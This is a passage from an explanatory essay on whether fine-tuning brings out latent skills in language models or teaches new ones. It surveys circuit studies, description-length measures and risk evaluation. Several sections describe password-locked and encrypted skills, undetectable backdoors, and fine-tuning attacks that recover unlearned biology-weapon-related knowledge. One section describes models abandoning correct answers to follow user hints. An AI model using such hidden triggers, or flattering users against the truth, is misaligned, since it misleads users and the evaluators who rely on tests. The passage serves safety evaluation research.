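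Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that this inference often fails. The standard training method penalises long vectors, so a feature that is merely weaker in the base model can shrink to zero there. The crosscoder may also represent a base-model feature as a combination of other features. Most of the 3,176 features that a standard crosscoder had found only in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B showed one of these problems. A crosscoder trained to keep only the most active features, instead of penalising long vectors, was much less prone to them. It still found features specific to the chat model, including several for refusing requests. Which features appeared to have been added by training therefore depended on how the crosscoder was trained.

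### Shared parts and idle circuits

Two different skills can share most of their machinery. Merullo and colleagues compared completing a sentence with the right name, as in the Anna and Tom example, with a task about colours. The colour prompt describes three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one. GPT2-Medium, an early language model from OpenAI, chose the right name every time but the right colour only 49.6% of the time. Of the 32 heads in the two circuits, 25 belonged to both, four only to the name circuit and three only to the colour circuit. An evaluator who knew only about this 78% overlap might expect the model to be good at both tasks.

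Circuits for different tasks don't always overlap. One that other researchers found for a greater-than task shares almost nothing with the name circuit. But both of Merullo and colleagues' tasks end by copying a word from the prompt, as many other tasks do. A shared answer format creates the same problem. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) finds partial reuse of heads between two tasks, but both require a yes or no, so the shared heads may produce the answer rather than weigh the evidence.

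The four heads missing from the colour circuit normally suppress wrong names. In the colour task, they were active but suppressed the wrong things or very little. When Merullo and colleagues forced them to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7%, and the model made no new mistakes. The later heads responded as they do in the name task, which is good evidence that this part of the circuit works for colours too.

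The experiment doesn't show that the model could have reached 93.7% unaided. The model always chose one of the three colours, so pointing out the two wrong ones reveals the answer. Merullo and colleagues suspect that the model works out which object the question is about too late for the suppressing heads to use it. If so, the base model has a circuit for rejecting wrong options but doesn't supply it with the right input, so only part of the skill is latent.

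### Small changes and large ones

Someone might hope to settle the matter by measuring how much the weights changed, but a tiny change can create a new computation. Take a unit with two inputs, x and y, each either 0 or 1, and the output

max(0, x + y − 1.5).

A unit that adds two inputs, each 0 or 1, and is active when the sum exceeds 1.5 computes "and", since both inputs must be 1. Changing 1.5 to 0.5 turns the "and" into "or", since the unit is then active when at least one input is 1. Conversely, reordering all the units in a layer, along with their connections, can change almost every weight in that layer while leaving the network's output the same for every input.

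*TuCo* (2025) proposes measuring the effect of fine-tuning on activations instead. Suppose that each layer of the fine-tuned network adds up the outputs of its old circuits and of new ones created by fine-tuning. Feeding the same input x to the base model's version of the layer gives the old part, so the new part is

f_tuned(x) − f_base(x).

This measure can be calculated without identifying any circuits, which makes it practical for large models, and it quantifies fine-tuning's contribution to each response. It can show that fine-tuning mattered to a response, but not whether fine-tuning built something new or adjusted something old. For example, if x is 1 and y is 0, the original unit outputs 0 and the altered unit outputs 0.5. The outputs differ by 0.5 even though only a threshold changed and no circuit was added.

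### What a convincing demonstration requires

To show that a skill was latent in the circuit sense, researchers would have to find the whole computation, from reading the question to producing the answer. They would have to show that it could already give correct answers in the base model, either in response to some prompt or under an intervention that doesn't supply the answer. They would also have to show that disabling it in the trained network removes the new behaviour, while disabling the same number of other components does not.

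*Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) comes close to this for one unwanted behavior. Chat models often switch from a correct answer to a wrong one when the user hints at the wrong one, for example by writing "I think the answer is B". In three of five models, resetting just eight attention heads to the values they had without the hint reversed 69% to 92% of these switches. Resetting random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8%.

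Most of the base models already followed such hints in plain text. In chat format they gave few correct answers that a hint could change, so comparing models in that format made it look as though later training had created the behavior. Gupta and colleagues then fine-tuned the base version of Llama-3.1-8B on about 200 ordinary assistant examples that contained no hints. It began to follow hints in chat format about as often as, or more often than, a model fine-tuned on 939,000 examples. Resetting eight heads that they had identified in Meta's own chat version undid 54% to 73% of the switches, while resetting random heads undid at most 3%.

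The 200 examples can't have taught the network to follow hints, and the same heads mattered afterwards. To check whether training had altered the heads themselves, Gupta and colleagues also copied the base model's weights for these heads into fully trained chat models, and the habit of following hints barely changed. But the eight heads leave between a quarter and a half of the switches unexplained, and they play only a modest role when the model writes free-form answers. In one larger model, the effect is spread over more heads. The results are strong evidence that the trained network reuses existing heads, but the experiment has not isolated the whole computation.

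The evidence is usually thinner for a skill. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models*, a 2026 conference paper, tests whether Llama-3.1-8B can judge how likely it is to be right. Before any training on this task, the model's stated confidence matched its actual uncertainty better than chance. Fine-tuning it to decide between answering and delegating a question also improved this match, although the training labels contained no confidence levels. Interventions on internal directions changed the reported confidence while largely preserving accuracy. These results suggest a weak latent skill that training strengthened, and the paper claims only a limited form of the skill.

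A related ability may have a different origin. According to *From Confession to Inhibition*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Macar et al. (2026) found that models can detect steering vectors inserted into their own activations, using a circuit that emerges during post-training. Both abilities could be called self-monitoring, but that shared label doesn't justify applying a conclusion about one to the other.

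### Looking inside the three networks

Locked's developers could find its multiplication circuit by running the model with the password. After fine-tuning the model on ten examples, they could disable that circuit and check whether the model still multiplied without the password. If it could no longer multiply but could still add and write ordinary text, the original circuit must have been producing the answers. The same test would work if unlocking had taken a million examples, when both EDL and a limit on the number of examples would wrongly suggest that the model had been taught to multiply. It could also work on the version that no prompt can unlock, provided the developers had located the circuit beforehand.

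For Untaught, patching could distinguish a network that applies a rule from one that looks up answers in a table. If the trained network works out "7 ⊛ 6" by repeated addition, it should hold a running total somewhere, which reaches 28 after four sevens. Replacing the 28 with 29 should change the answer from 42 to 43. A network that looks up the product has no running total to replace.

Finding repeated addition wouldn't prove that multiplication was latent, because the part that counts the additions might be new. But Untaught could already do small problems when a prompt defined the symbol. If the trained network solves those problems with the same circuits Untaught used, then multiplication of small numbers was latent under the circuit definition, even though the rule first came from the prompt. The network might also use repeated addition for small numbers and a memorised table for large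 ones, in which case the skill was partly latent and partly taught.

A program that searches for circuits will return the most important connections in Untrained too, because some connections always have more effect than others. But no prompt makes Untrained multiply, so these connections don't meet the requirement that the computation work before training. A researcher could train a mask that selects a multiplying subnetwork from the random weights, but the skill would then come from the mask.

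## Do the definitions agree on hard cases?

The table compares what the main definitions and tests imply about whether multiplication was already in the three invented networks. "Locked" refers to the version with a working password.

| Definition or test | Locked | Untaught | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network would succeed if it tried | present | present, once a prompt defines ⊛ | absent |
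| 100 training examples bring the skill out | present | absent | absent |
| The network shortens the program the task needs | hardly at all | hardly at all | not at all |
| Training adds few bits (EDL) | present (60 bits) | unclear (60,000 bits) | absent (60 million bits) |
| The trained network uses circuits it already had | present | present for small numbers, if the circuits match | absent |

Untrained lacks the skill in every row, and Locked has it in every row but one. That row differs because one line of Python can multiply, so a network has almost nothing to contribute. If the skill were translation into Finnish, the entries in that row would be "nearly all", "part" and "almost none".

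The rows conflict over Untaught, but the reason is hard to identify because Untaught has some arithmetic skills, lacks others and also has to learn a new symbol. Cases that each have one unusual feature make the causes easier to find.

### A phone number

Olmo3-32B probably knew a lot of mathematics before the 4,358-bit program got it to 72.2% on school mathematics. The same number of bits could store about 131 strangers' phone numbers, at about 33 bits each, none of which the network knew beforehand.

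Several tests wrongly count this as elicitation. The network can produce the number after one training example, which is well within any budget of examples. The EDL is about 33 bits, and each later answer also takes 33 fewer bits to encode, so the ratio is 1, as one would expect from a very clear case of elicitation. The network may also recall the number with the same circuits it uses for other facts. These tests measure how much training the network needed or which circuits it used, so they can't detect that the training supplied the whole answer.

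The subtraction proposed by Vergara-Browne and colleagues corrects the verdict on the number, which takes 33 bits with or without the network, so the network contributes nothing. For mathematics, if we assume, for illustration, that no program shorter than a million bits could score 72.2% without a network, the network would contribute at least 1,000,000 − 4,358 = 995,642 bits, or over 99% of what the task requires.

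The corrected verdict is a matter of degree. Suppose the question mentions the stranger's city, and the network already stores that city's three-digit area code. The program then needs to supply only the other seven digits, about 23 bits. The remaining 10 bits, about 30% of the answer, were already in the network.

### A skill behind a key

Suppose developers train a network to translate English into Finnish, but only when the prompt contains a random 256-bit key. The key is nearly eight times as long as the phone number but contains no information about Finnish. Subtraction handles this case well too, because a translation program written without the network would have to be very long.

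The developers can access the skill because they have the key. Anyone without it would have to guess from about 10⁷⁷ possibilities, far more than any computer could try.

The evaluator may not need to guess the password, though. If the network contains a working translation circuit and a separate part that blocks its output, an evaluator with access to the weights can remove the block by training, as Greenblatt and colleagues did with their locked models. This training doesn't require finding the password, so a longer password need not make it harder.

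The developers could instead encrypt the weights of the translation circuit and have the network decrypt them with the key as it runs. Without the key, those weights would look like random numbers, so training on a few sample translations would not recover the circuit. An evaluator would probably need as many examples, and measure as large an EDL, as with a network that had never learned Finnish. But this network did learn Finnish in earlier training, and the key is still enough to make it translate.

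*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows how to plant a backdoor in any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, assuming that secure digital signatures exist. Anyone with the key can change how the classifier labels an input by altering the input slightly. Someone who can only query the classifier cannot feasibly find even one input on which it differs from the original. So a failed search for a trigger is poor evidence that there isn't one. But the theorem is about changed classifications, which are much simpler than a skill like translation, and it doesn't limit what an evaluator could achieve by training the network on correct answers.

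The key also exposes a gap in the program-length definition, which ignores running time. A short program could try every key in turn and keep the first one that produces readable Finnish. It would never finish in practice, but it would still count as short, however long the key was. A time limit would exclude this program, and the result would then depend on whether the evaluator has the key.

### Two skills that a network cannot combine

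A network may be able to do f and g separately but fail when asked to do g and then f. Yuan, Chen and colleagues studied this in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), using 25 functions that transform strings of letters and have meaningless names. For example, func_16 removes adjacent repeated letters, so it turns "tihess" into "tihes".

They first showed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the definitions and collected about 116,000 correct solutions to single-function problems. They then fine-tuned the model on these solutions with the definitions deleted from the prompts, so that it had to remember what each name meant. In a second stage, they trained copies of this model in different ways and tested them on nested functions. The second stage used one group of functions and the test used another, so no tested combination had appeared in training.

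| Second-stage training | Two nested functions | Three nested functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | below 25% | near 0% |
| Imitating its own correct answers to two-function problems | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on two-function problems | 64% | 27% |

The model in the first row got about 90% of single functions right. If it had applied one function after another with the same reliability, it would have scored about 81% with two functions and 73% with three. Longer strings in the middle of a problem might lower these figures, but probably not to zero. Yuan and colleagues had another language model sort the errors on three-function problems. Before reinforcement learning on two-function problems, more than half of the answers ignored the nesting and over a third misread it. Afterwards, none ignored it, and most failures were mistakes in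 applying a single function.

On problems with five nested functions, the model trained on one- and two-function problems beat the first-stage model by 4 points with one attempt and by about 25 points with 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues found the opposite pattern in mathematics. With a budget of 1,024 samples, the gain would count as creation under Li and Liu's definition.

However, by the program-length definition, the first-stage model already had most of the skill. A few lines of Python could prompt it for the inner function's result, insert that result into a second prompt, and ask for the outer function's result. The model could apply each function but couldn't combine them on its own. Yuan and colleagues define a new skill as a strategy that combines existing abilities to solve previously unsolvable problems.

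The first stage may have caused some of the difficulty. It trained the model on thousands of solutions that each used a single function, so the model may have learned to use only one. Before that, Llama could probably follow nested calls in ordinary code. If so, reinforcement learning partly undid damage, as it does in a locked model. Testing the original Llama on nested functions, with the definitions in the prompt, would help settle this.

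The training on strings also improved performance on Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. Accuracy with three numbers rose from about 17% to 35%, without any reinforcement learning on the game. A model that had not learned the basics of Countdown failed completely. The training could have taught a general ability to combine skills or removed a general bad habit; these results are consistent with both.

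In other experiments too, practising the parts was usually not enough. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained on two mathematical skills separately often scored above 69% on each, but in almost all cases failed when a problem needed both. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained models to insert and delete items in data structures such as lists. Practice on single operations barely helped with sequences of operations, while practice on sequences helped with both. They attribute this to early mistakes, which corrupt every later step, and to the half-finished structures in long problems, which may not resemble anything in the single-step training data. Some failures to combine skills may therefore come from individual skills that are less reliable than they look.

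*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports an exception. After reinforcement learning on programs that simulate moving objects, a model fully solved 60–70% of problems with unseen combinations, such as a moving box with gravity. Before training, it solved almost none. The paper suggests that merging pieces of code is easier than inventing new reasoning steps.

Training on simple combinations often helps with harder ones. In *Composition-RL* (2026), models trained on pairs of linked problems did better on chains of three than models trained on the original problems. With 4-billion-weight models, the pair-trained model averaged 69% accuracy and the other 40%. With 30-billion-weight models, the averages were 78% and 58%. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) reports that models trained on Countdown also improved on expressions with unfamiliar structures,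 so they had learned more than how to write longer solutions.

The best evidence that reinforcement learning builds something new comes from Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe's *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026). They pretrained a network on sequences of simple rules for rewriting symbols, so they knew exactly what it had been shown and could check every step it produced. Reinforcement learning first made the single steps more reliable. The network then began to merge several steps into valid shortcuts, which it reused on other problems. A network trained instead to imitate its own successes improved at first, then stalled and produced many invalid shortcuts. In a test on simplifying logic circuits, Qwen3-4B trained with reinforcement learning found compressed solutions within 16 samples that the model before this training rarely found in 1,024.

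*Select and Improve* tested composition in arithmetic and found no such gain when the model had learned only single problems. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five problems helped only if the earlier fine-tuning had included chains of two. The paper notes that this is in tension with the work on string functions. The results may differ because the models had different starting points. Reinforcement learning needs an occasional success to reward, so a model that sometimes solves two-function problems can improve, while one that has never practised any chain may fail every attempt at a chain of three. If so, both results fit the same account of how this training works, and a failure to improve doesn't show that the model lacked the ability to combine skills.

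### A language learned from a book

Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea, has fewer than 200 speakers and hardly any presence on the web. In *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (2023), Tanzer, Suzgun and colleagues gave language models material from a grammar of Kalamang and asked them to translate. A model that uses this material to translate successfully has learned something without any change to its weights.

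The definition based on trying allows any prompt, so it would count such a model as able to translate Kalamang. Greenblatt and colleagues would exclude the book as an unreasonable prompt, since it serves the same purpose as the French–English dictionary they rule out. A program-length measure includes the book in the program. If the book had 200,000 tokens and the network could compress it to 3 bits per token, the book would add 600,000 bits, far more than the mathematics program contains. The network would still contribute its English and general knowledge of how languages work.

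EDL counts only the bits in the answers, so it would not count the information in the book if the book were attached to every question. An example such as "7 ⊛ 6 = 42" can select an operation the network has already learned. But no prompt can select Kalamang if the network was never trained on it, so the words and rules have to come from the book.

An evaluator could check this by writing a false grammar book that reverses the word order and swaps word meanings. If the network follows the false book as well as the true one, its translations come from the book. If it keeps reverting to real Kalamang, it had probably learned some of the language beforehand.

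Translating Kalamang and translating a language when given its grammar book are different skills, and a network can have the second without the first. Similarly, someone who can learn a language from a book in a week doesn't already speak every language that has a grammar book. The network has the skill of learning from a book before anyone supplies one. The arithmetic problems in *Select and Improve* call for a similar ability. Each problem begins with a fresh random code for the numbers, in which "e10" might stand for 7. The model can already know how to use such a code, even though it can't have known that particular code in advance.

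Even the second description may be too generous. *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (Aycock, Stap and colleagues, 2024) found that nearly all the benefit came from the book's translated example sentences and very little from its explanations of grammar. The models seem to have been better at imitating examples than at applying stated rules.

### Vague or incoherent?

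"Latent" is a vague word, like "tall". Some people are plainly tall and others plainly aren't, though no exact height separates the two groups. Similarly, no exact number of examples marks the point where elicitation becomes teaching. This vagueness is no reason to doubt the verdict on Locked, which needs 10 examples, or Untrained, which needs 10 million.

Incoherence is a worse problem, because the rules for using a word then contradict each other even in a clear case. If a skill was already present when a very short addition brings it out, but not present when the addition supplied it, then the phone number both was and wasn't in the network. Changing the limit for "very short" doesn't help, because a limit below 33 bits would exclude the phone number but also the 4,358-bit program for mathematics, a leading example of elicitation, so one of the rules has to change.

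Each rule is coherent by itself. The rules contradict each other only when someone uses one word for both how much effort a skill took and where its content came from. The encrypted translator raises the same problem, because its Finnish came from earlier training but people without the key can't access it.

### Three positions

One could respond that a single real boundary exists and that imperfect tests misclassify the hard cases. Donoway and colleagues come closest to this view. They describe elicitation and teaching as qualitatively different, and suggest that the roughly hundredfold gap between their adapter thresholds points to a fundamental distinction. The best argument for a boundary is that the signs often occur together. In the clearest cases, a skill that needs few examples also spreads to problems outside the training data, adds few bits and uses old circuits. Doctors similarly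 infer a disease from a group of symptoms, and one misleading symptom doesn't show that the disease isn't real. However, the signs conflict in the experiments on combining skills, even though nobody tried to disguise anything. The network already had the component skills but couldn't combine them, and both facts matter for what it could do.

Another position is that several legitimate distinctions share a name. "Jade" similarly refers to two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which people long took for one. None of the papers discussed here defends this position in general, but Li and Liu lean towards it when they ask anyone who claims that training created a capability to specify the mechanism, and say that different explanations need different evidence. One argument for the position is that the definitions stop conflicting once the question is specific. It is consistent to say that the phone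 number was new but easy to add, and that the encrypted Finnish was already there but hard to reach without the key.

However, Vergara-Browne and colleagues show that some distinctions that seem separate, such as how many examples a skill takes and how many parameters have to change, can be measured on one scale, program length. This scale does not account for the search for the program, its running time or the circuits involved, so it unites only some of the distinctions.

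A more drastic proposal is to drop the word "latent" and instead report how large a program a model needs to reach a given score on a task. Vergara-Browne and colleagues define a term for this, although they don't propose abandoning the word. They call a model (b, δ)-adaptable to a task if a program of at most b bits gets it to a score of at least δ. Olmo3-32B, for example, is (4,358 bits, 72.2%)-adaptable to school mathematics. One could argue that two evaluators who agree on all such measurements can disagree only about what to call "latent".

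The phone number is the best objection to this proposal. The count of 33 bits is correct, but we can't tell from it that the network will know no other strangers' numbers, whereas the mathematics program lets the network solve problems that the program's author never saw. An evaluator could add that information to the count, but this would mean recording what the addition supplied and what the network contributed, which amounts to drawing the old distinction.

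### Two groups or a continuum?

If measurements of many skills fell into two groups with a gap between them, that would be evidence for a single boundary. The preview by Donoway and colleagues reports two distinct patterns of EDL. However, measuring clear examples of elicitation and teaching will tend to produce two groups even if intermediate cases are common.

Other evidence looks more like a continuum. In the medical experiment, the model learned a term faster when more of its earlier samples had been correct. Scores in the program-length experiments rise over a wide range of lengths, and circuits before and after training overlap to varying degrees.

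A single training run can also provide cases between latent and newly taught. The invented slow learner from the discussion of EDL has a loss that falls evenly over a thousand examples, and we can treat copies saved at different points in its training as different base models. The table shows the EDL of the remaining training for each copy.

| Examples already learned | Remaining EDL |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2,750 bits |
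| 500 | 688 bits |
| 750 | 172 bits |
| 900 | 28 bits |

The first copy is a case of teaching and the last looks like elicitation, but they differ only in how much of the same training they received. If a skill appears suddenly, very few copies would have intermediate values. For instance, the image generators of Park, Okawa and colleagues learned to draw small blue circles at a fairly definite point in training, and the rewriting network of Abdulsalam and colleagues went through distinct phases. Whether there is a gap may therefore depend on the skill.

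Existing measurements show a large difference between extreme cases, but they don't rule out intermediate ones. A better test would be to train a series of networks, each with more exposure to a skill than the last, then give each the same fine-tuning and record its EDL, its success under repeated sampling and its reuse of circuits. If there is one real boundary, all three measures should change sharply at about the same amount of exposure.

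## Which definitions can support a judgement about risk?

A developer who publishes a model's weights can't take them back, and anyone who downloads them can fine-tune the model for any purpose. A developer who keeps the weights on its own servers controls who may change them, but the unmodified model will still process web pages, emails and instructions that nobody has tested it on. A dangerous skill that appears only after fine-tuning on a thousand examples could therefore be decisive for a developer considering whether to publish the weights, but matter little to one who plans to keep them private.

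Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* distinguishes two purposes of elicitation. Human-bounding elicitation estimates the most people could make a model do by prompting it, giving it tools or fine-tuning it. Generalization-bounding elicitation estimates the most the model might do if something it encounters during use triggers dangerous behaviour. Evaluators use similar techniques for both, so one fine-tuning experiment can serve either purpose, but the result means something different in each case.

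To judge the risk from what people could make a model do, an evaluator doesn't need to decide whether a skill was latent or newly taught. Suppose 500 examples, which cost $5,000 to collect, are enough to make a network do something dangerous. An attacker gets the skill for $5,000 whether the examples brought out knowledge from pretraining or supplied it. The evaluator needs to know the total cost of the data, computing, labour and expertise, and how it compares with the cost of getting the same help without this network. This comparison also covers the case where the network only repeats facts that the attacker put in, as with the stranger's phone number, because the network then saves the attacker nothing.

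The risk from a model in use depends on what it can do with its present weights on the inputs it may receive. The version of Locked that no prompt can unlock poses no such risk until someone fine-tunes it, even though it once multiplied well. Untaught already poses this risk, because a web page that defines the symbol ⊛ could be enough to make it multiply small numbers. A skill's origin matters here only as evidence, because if a skill from earlier training is still in the weights, an input that nobody has tried might bring it out.

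### What each definition can tell a developer

Under Harding and Sharadin's definition, a network has a capability if its attempts at a task would succeed under some prompt. This suits decisions about an unmodified model. A success shows that the model has the capability, and the same prompt can work for someone else, but a failure may only mean that the evaluator missed the right prompt. The definition can also cause false alarms because it counts prompts that will never occur, such as a random 256-bit key that the developers have destroyed. It is too narrow for published weights, because attackers can also fine-tune them.

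A limited budget is the natural basis for decisions about published weights, provided the evaluator matches the budget to the people who might misuse the model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested gpt-oss, whose weights OpenAI published in August 2025, on professional-level hacking exercises. They estimated that it would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75% of them. Whether an attacker could make that many attempts depends on the setting. Someone searching public source code for flaws on a private computer might be able to, but someone trying to break into a live system without being noticed probably couldn't.

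EDL, the number of useful bits a network gains from training answers, is easy to calculate from the log of a fine-tuning run before release. It approximates an attacker's costs only where writing the answers is the main expense, because it ignores computing time and the work of finding a good training method. A low value is a warning for both kinds of decision, but a high value offers little reassurance, since an attacker may find a more efficient way to train the network.

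A definition based on circuits could in principle be more useful to a developer who keeps the weights private. If researchers found a complete circuit for a dangerous skill in the unmodified network, they would have strong evidence that some input could trigger it, even if every tested prompt had failed. But no one could yet use this method to clear a large model for release, because a failed search doesn't show that no circuit exists, and researchers have traced complete computations only for fairly simple tasks.

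### Why failed attempts don't establish safety

Let c be the lowest cost at which anyone could get a given skill out of a network. Evaluators try several methods, and the ones that succeed cost c₁, c₂ and so on. The true lowest cost can't be higher than the cheapest of these:

c ≤ min(c₁, c₂, …).

If the cheapest successful method the evaluators find costs $5,000 and the attackers can afford $50,000, the evaluators have shown that the model is dangerous, because a better method could only lower the price. If the cheapest one they find costs $5 million, or if every method they try fails, they have not shown that the model is safe, because somebody else may know a way to do it for $500.

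Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) make the same point in terms of behaviour in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. The worst behaviour that testers find by prompting is only a lower limit on the worst the model could produce. To argue for safety from failed attempts, a developer must also assume that the testers were at least as skilled, well funded and persistent as the attackers. That may be reasonable if the attacker is one person with a small budget, but it is harder to defend for published weights, because attackers can keep trying for years with methods that didn't exist at the time of the test.

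Developers have sometimes responded to this doubt by taking precautions without proof of danger. In 2025 Anthropic activated stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain or make weapons of mass destruction. As a precaution, OpenAI also treated its ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry.

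### Could program length guide the release of weights?

I(Tδ; θ) is the amount by which a network θ shortens the program needed to reach score δ on task T. Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest using it to judge whether a network's weights are safe to publish. They write that if it is low for an unsafe task, releasing the weights doesn't make the task easier.

That inference fails for tasks with short solutions that are hard to find. For example, a program that exploits an unknown flaw in a piece of software might be 1,000 bytes long, or 8,000 bits. A program that prints it needs little more than 8,000 bits without any network, so the value of I can't be larger than that, which is tiny compared with the size of a language model. But if nobody knows the flaw and the network can find it in an afternoon, publishing the weights makes the task far easier.

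The measure can also overstate risk. The network with the encrypted Finnish translation circuit has a high I for translation, yet publishing its weights without the key would give outsiders almost no help with Finnish. Both errors arise because program length doesn't reflect how hard the program is to find.

A short addition can still matter because it is easy to share. One skilled team might spend months finding it, but anyone could then copy the result. The 26-byte adapter for school mathematics, for example, would fit into a text message. An evaluator should therefore ask what resources the first success would take and how easily others could reuse it.

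Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge that they can't measure I directly. I is the difference between two program lengths, and experiments give only an upper limit on each. Suppose the shortest known program takes 10¹¹ bits without the network and 10⁶ bits with it. These figures would prove only that I is somewhere between zero and 10¹¹ bits.

The comparison with having no network at all is also the wrong one for most releases, because attackers can already download other models. If φ stands for the models that are already public, and C for the length of the shortest program, a better measure of what a new release adds would be

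C(Tδ|φ) − C(Tδ|φ, θ).

If the best program that uses a public model takes 5,000 bits, and the new weights reduce this to 4,800, the release saves at most 200 bits by these estimates, even though I may be enormous for both models. An exact copy of a public model would have the same high I as the original but add nothing. Vergara-Browne and colleagues already let programs use Python libraries without counting the libraries' length, so treating public models the same way would be a small change to their method, though it would not solve the problem of search.

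### Knowledge that developers try to remove

A skill is much easier to recover if training only hid it than if training removed it. The best evidence for this comes from unlearning, which is further training meant to delete particular knowledge from a finished model.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, devised an early test that distinguishes hidden knowledge from knowledge that the test teaches. They took facts that are practically impossible to guess from one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and applied unlearning to all of them. They then retrained the model on 628 of the facts and tested it on 157 others. The retraining data didn't contain the test answers, so any large recovery had to come from knowledge still in the weights. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi used the same logic when they held back half of their gene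 terms.

For facts from pretraining, the retrained models reached at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model had after the same retraining. That percentage includes lucky guesses, but it is far above what guessing alone could achieve. With four options per question, a model that only guesses scores 25%, which would count as a recovery of 31% if the original model scored 80%. As a check, Deeb and Roger gave the same kind of retraining to a model that had never seen a set of invented birthdays, and it reached only 31.2% on the birthdays they held back.

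The results were different when Deeb and Roger first taught a model the invented birthdays by fine-tuning and then tried to remove them. Recovery was below 35% for two of the three unlearning methods, so those two may really have removed most of that knowledge. A method that works on recently taught facts can therefore fail on facts from pretraining. They also note that their test is hard to apply to skills such as coding, because practicing one part of a skill usually helps with the others.

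Che and colleagues tried to recover knowledge that eight unlearning methods were meant to remove from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They scored the models on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of biology that is harmless in itself but related to biological weapons. Prompt attacks changed only the text given to the model, while tampering attacks changed its weights or internal activations. The table shows four of the eight methods.

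| Unlearning method | Score after unlearning | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| RR | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

An evaluator who used only prompts would conclude that RR had removed the knowledge, since 28% is close to guessing. The fine-tuning attacks used at most 128 examples and 16 updates to the weights. For six of the eight methods, one update on 64 examples raised the score by more than 25 points. TAR resisted nearly all the fine-tuning attacks but made the model much less fluent, lowering its score on a test of long answers from 0.78 to 0.12.

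Part of such a recovery could come from skill at taking tests. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always picking the longest answer on WMDP-Bio scores 46%. The recovered scores for ELM, RR and RMU are well above that, so this strategy might explain some of the gain but not all of it.

These results are also useful for models whose weights stay private. Across 65 versions of the model, the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best of five prompt attacks in 64 cases. Compared with a private set of prompt attacks from the UK AI Security Institute, it did at least as well in 60 cases. Fine-tuning can therefore give a cautious estimate of what undiscovered prompts might achieve. The five exceptions in the second comparison show that this estimate isn't a guaranteed upper limit, and all 65 versions came from the same base model.

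### Knowledge that a network never learned

O'Brien and colleagues instead tried to keep knowledge related to biological threats out of models from the start. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. For some, they removed documents that might contain such knowledge. Their strongest filter discarded about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9% in a shorter final stage. The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on tests of unrelated knowledge.

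This design provides a comparison that experiments on locked models usually lack. The filtered and unfiltered models have the same architecture and nearly the same training, so a difference in how fast they learn dangerous material should mostly reflect what was in the discarded documents. However, the filtered models still beat random guessing when shown the answer options, which could reflect knowledge that the filtering missed or cues in the questions.

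O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning on 24,453 documents about the filtered subjects. The filtered models substantially resisted this for up to 10,000 updates on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models whose developers had suppressed the knowledge after pretraining. The difference was even clearer with fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text, which quickly undid the suppression but left the filtered models' scores unchanged. That text was not about dangerous biology, so the suppressed models must have kept the knowledge they recovered.

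Origin can therefore help an evaluator predict the resources an attack needs, but it doesn't matter once the evaluator knows them. Each of the fine-tuning attacks took about 17 hours on two powerful graphics processors, which is little computing time for anyone able to fine-tune a model at all. Good data may be the bigger obstacle. The WMDP team reported spending over $200,000 on its datasets and tests, and O'Brien and colleagues think that dangerous data could be harder to assemble than their relatively harmless substitute. They also acknowledge that 300 million tokens isn't a large amount of fine-tuning in absolute terms.

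Filtering gives much weaker protection when someone supplies the missing knowledge in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and showed the models the relevant abstract with each question. The filtered models answered well, applying facts they had never learned in training. A developer planning to give such a model a search tool therefore can't assume it will lack the filtered knowledge, although a person with the same tool could look that knowledge up without the model. Adding a suppression method to the filtering stopped the models from using the abstracts this way, but no defence withstood fine-tuning combined with access to the abstracts.

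The approach may also work only for certain skills. Other teams filtered toxic text out of the training data, and their models were sometimes easier to prompt into producing toxic text than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts that come from a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to obey harmful requests. Hacking would be hard to classify, since much of the knowledge it needs is ordinary programming.

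O'Brien and colleagues trained some models on documents full of deliberately false biology, expecting the false facts to make the true ones harder to learn. Instead, the filtered models' scores often rose. The false documents can't have taught the right answers. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the documents made the models more familiar with biological language and better at exploiting cues in the questions. A higher score after fine-tuning therefore doesn't always mean that the training brought out or taught knowledge, and an evaluator should rule out explanations like these before asking which of the two happened.

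### A worst-case test before a real release

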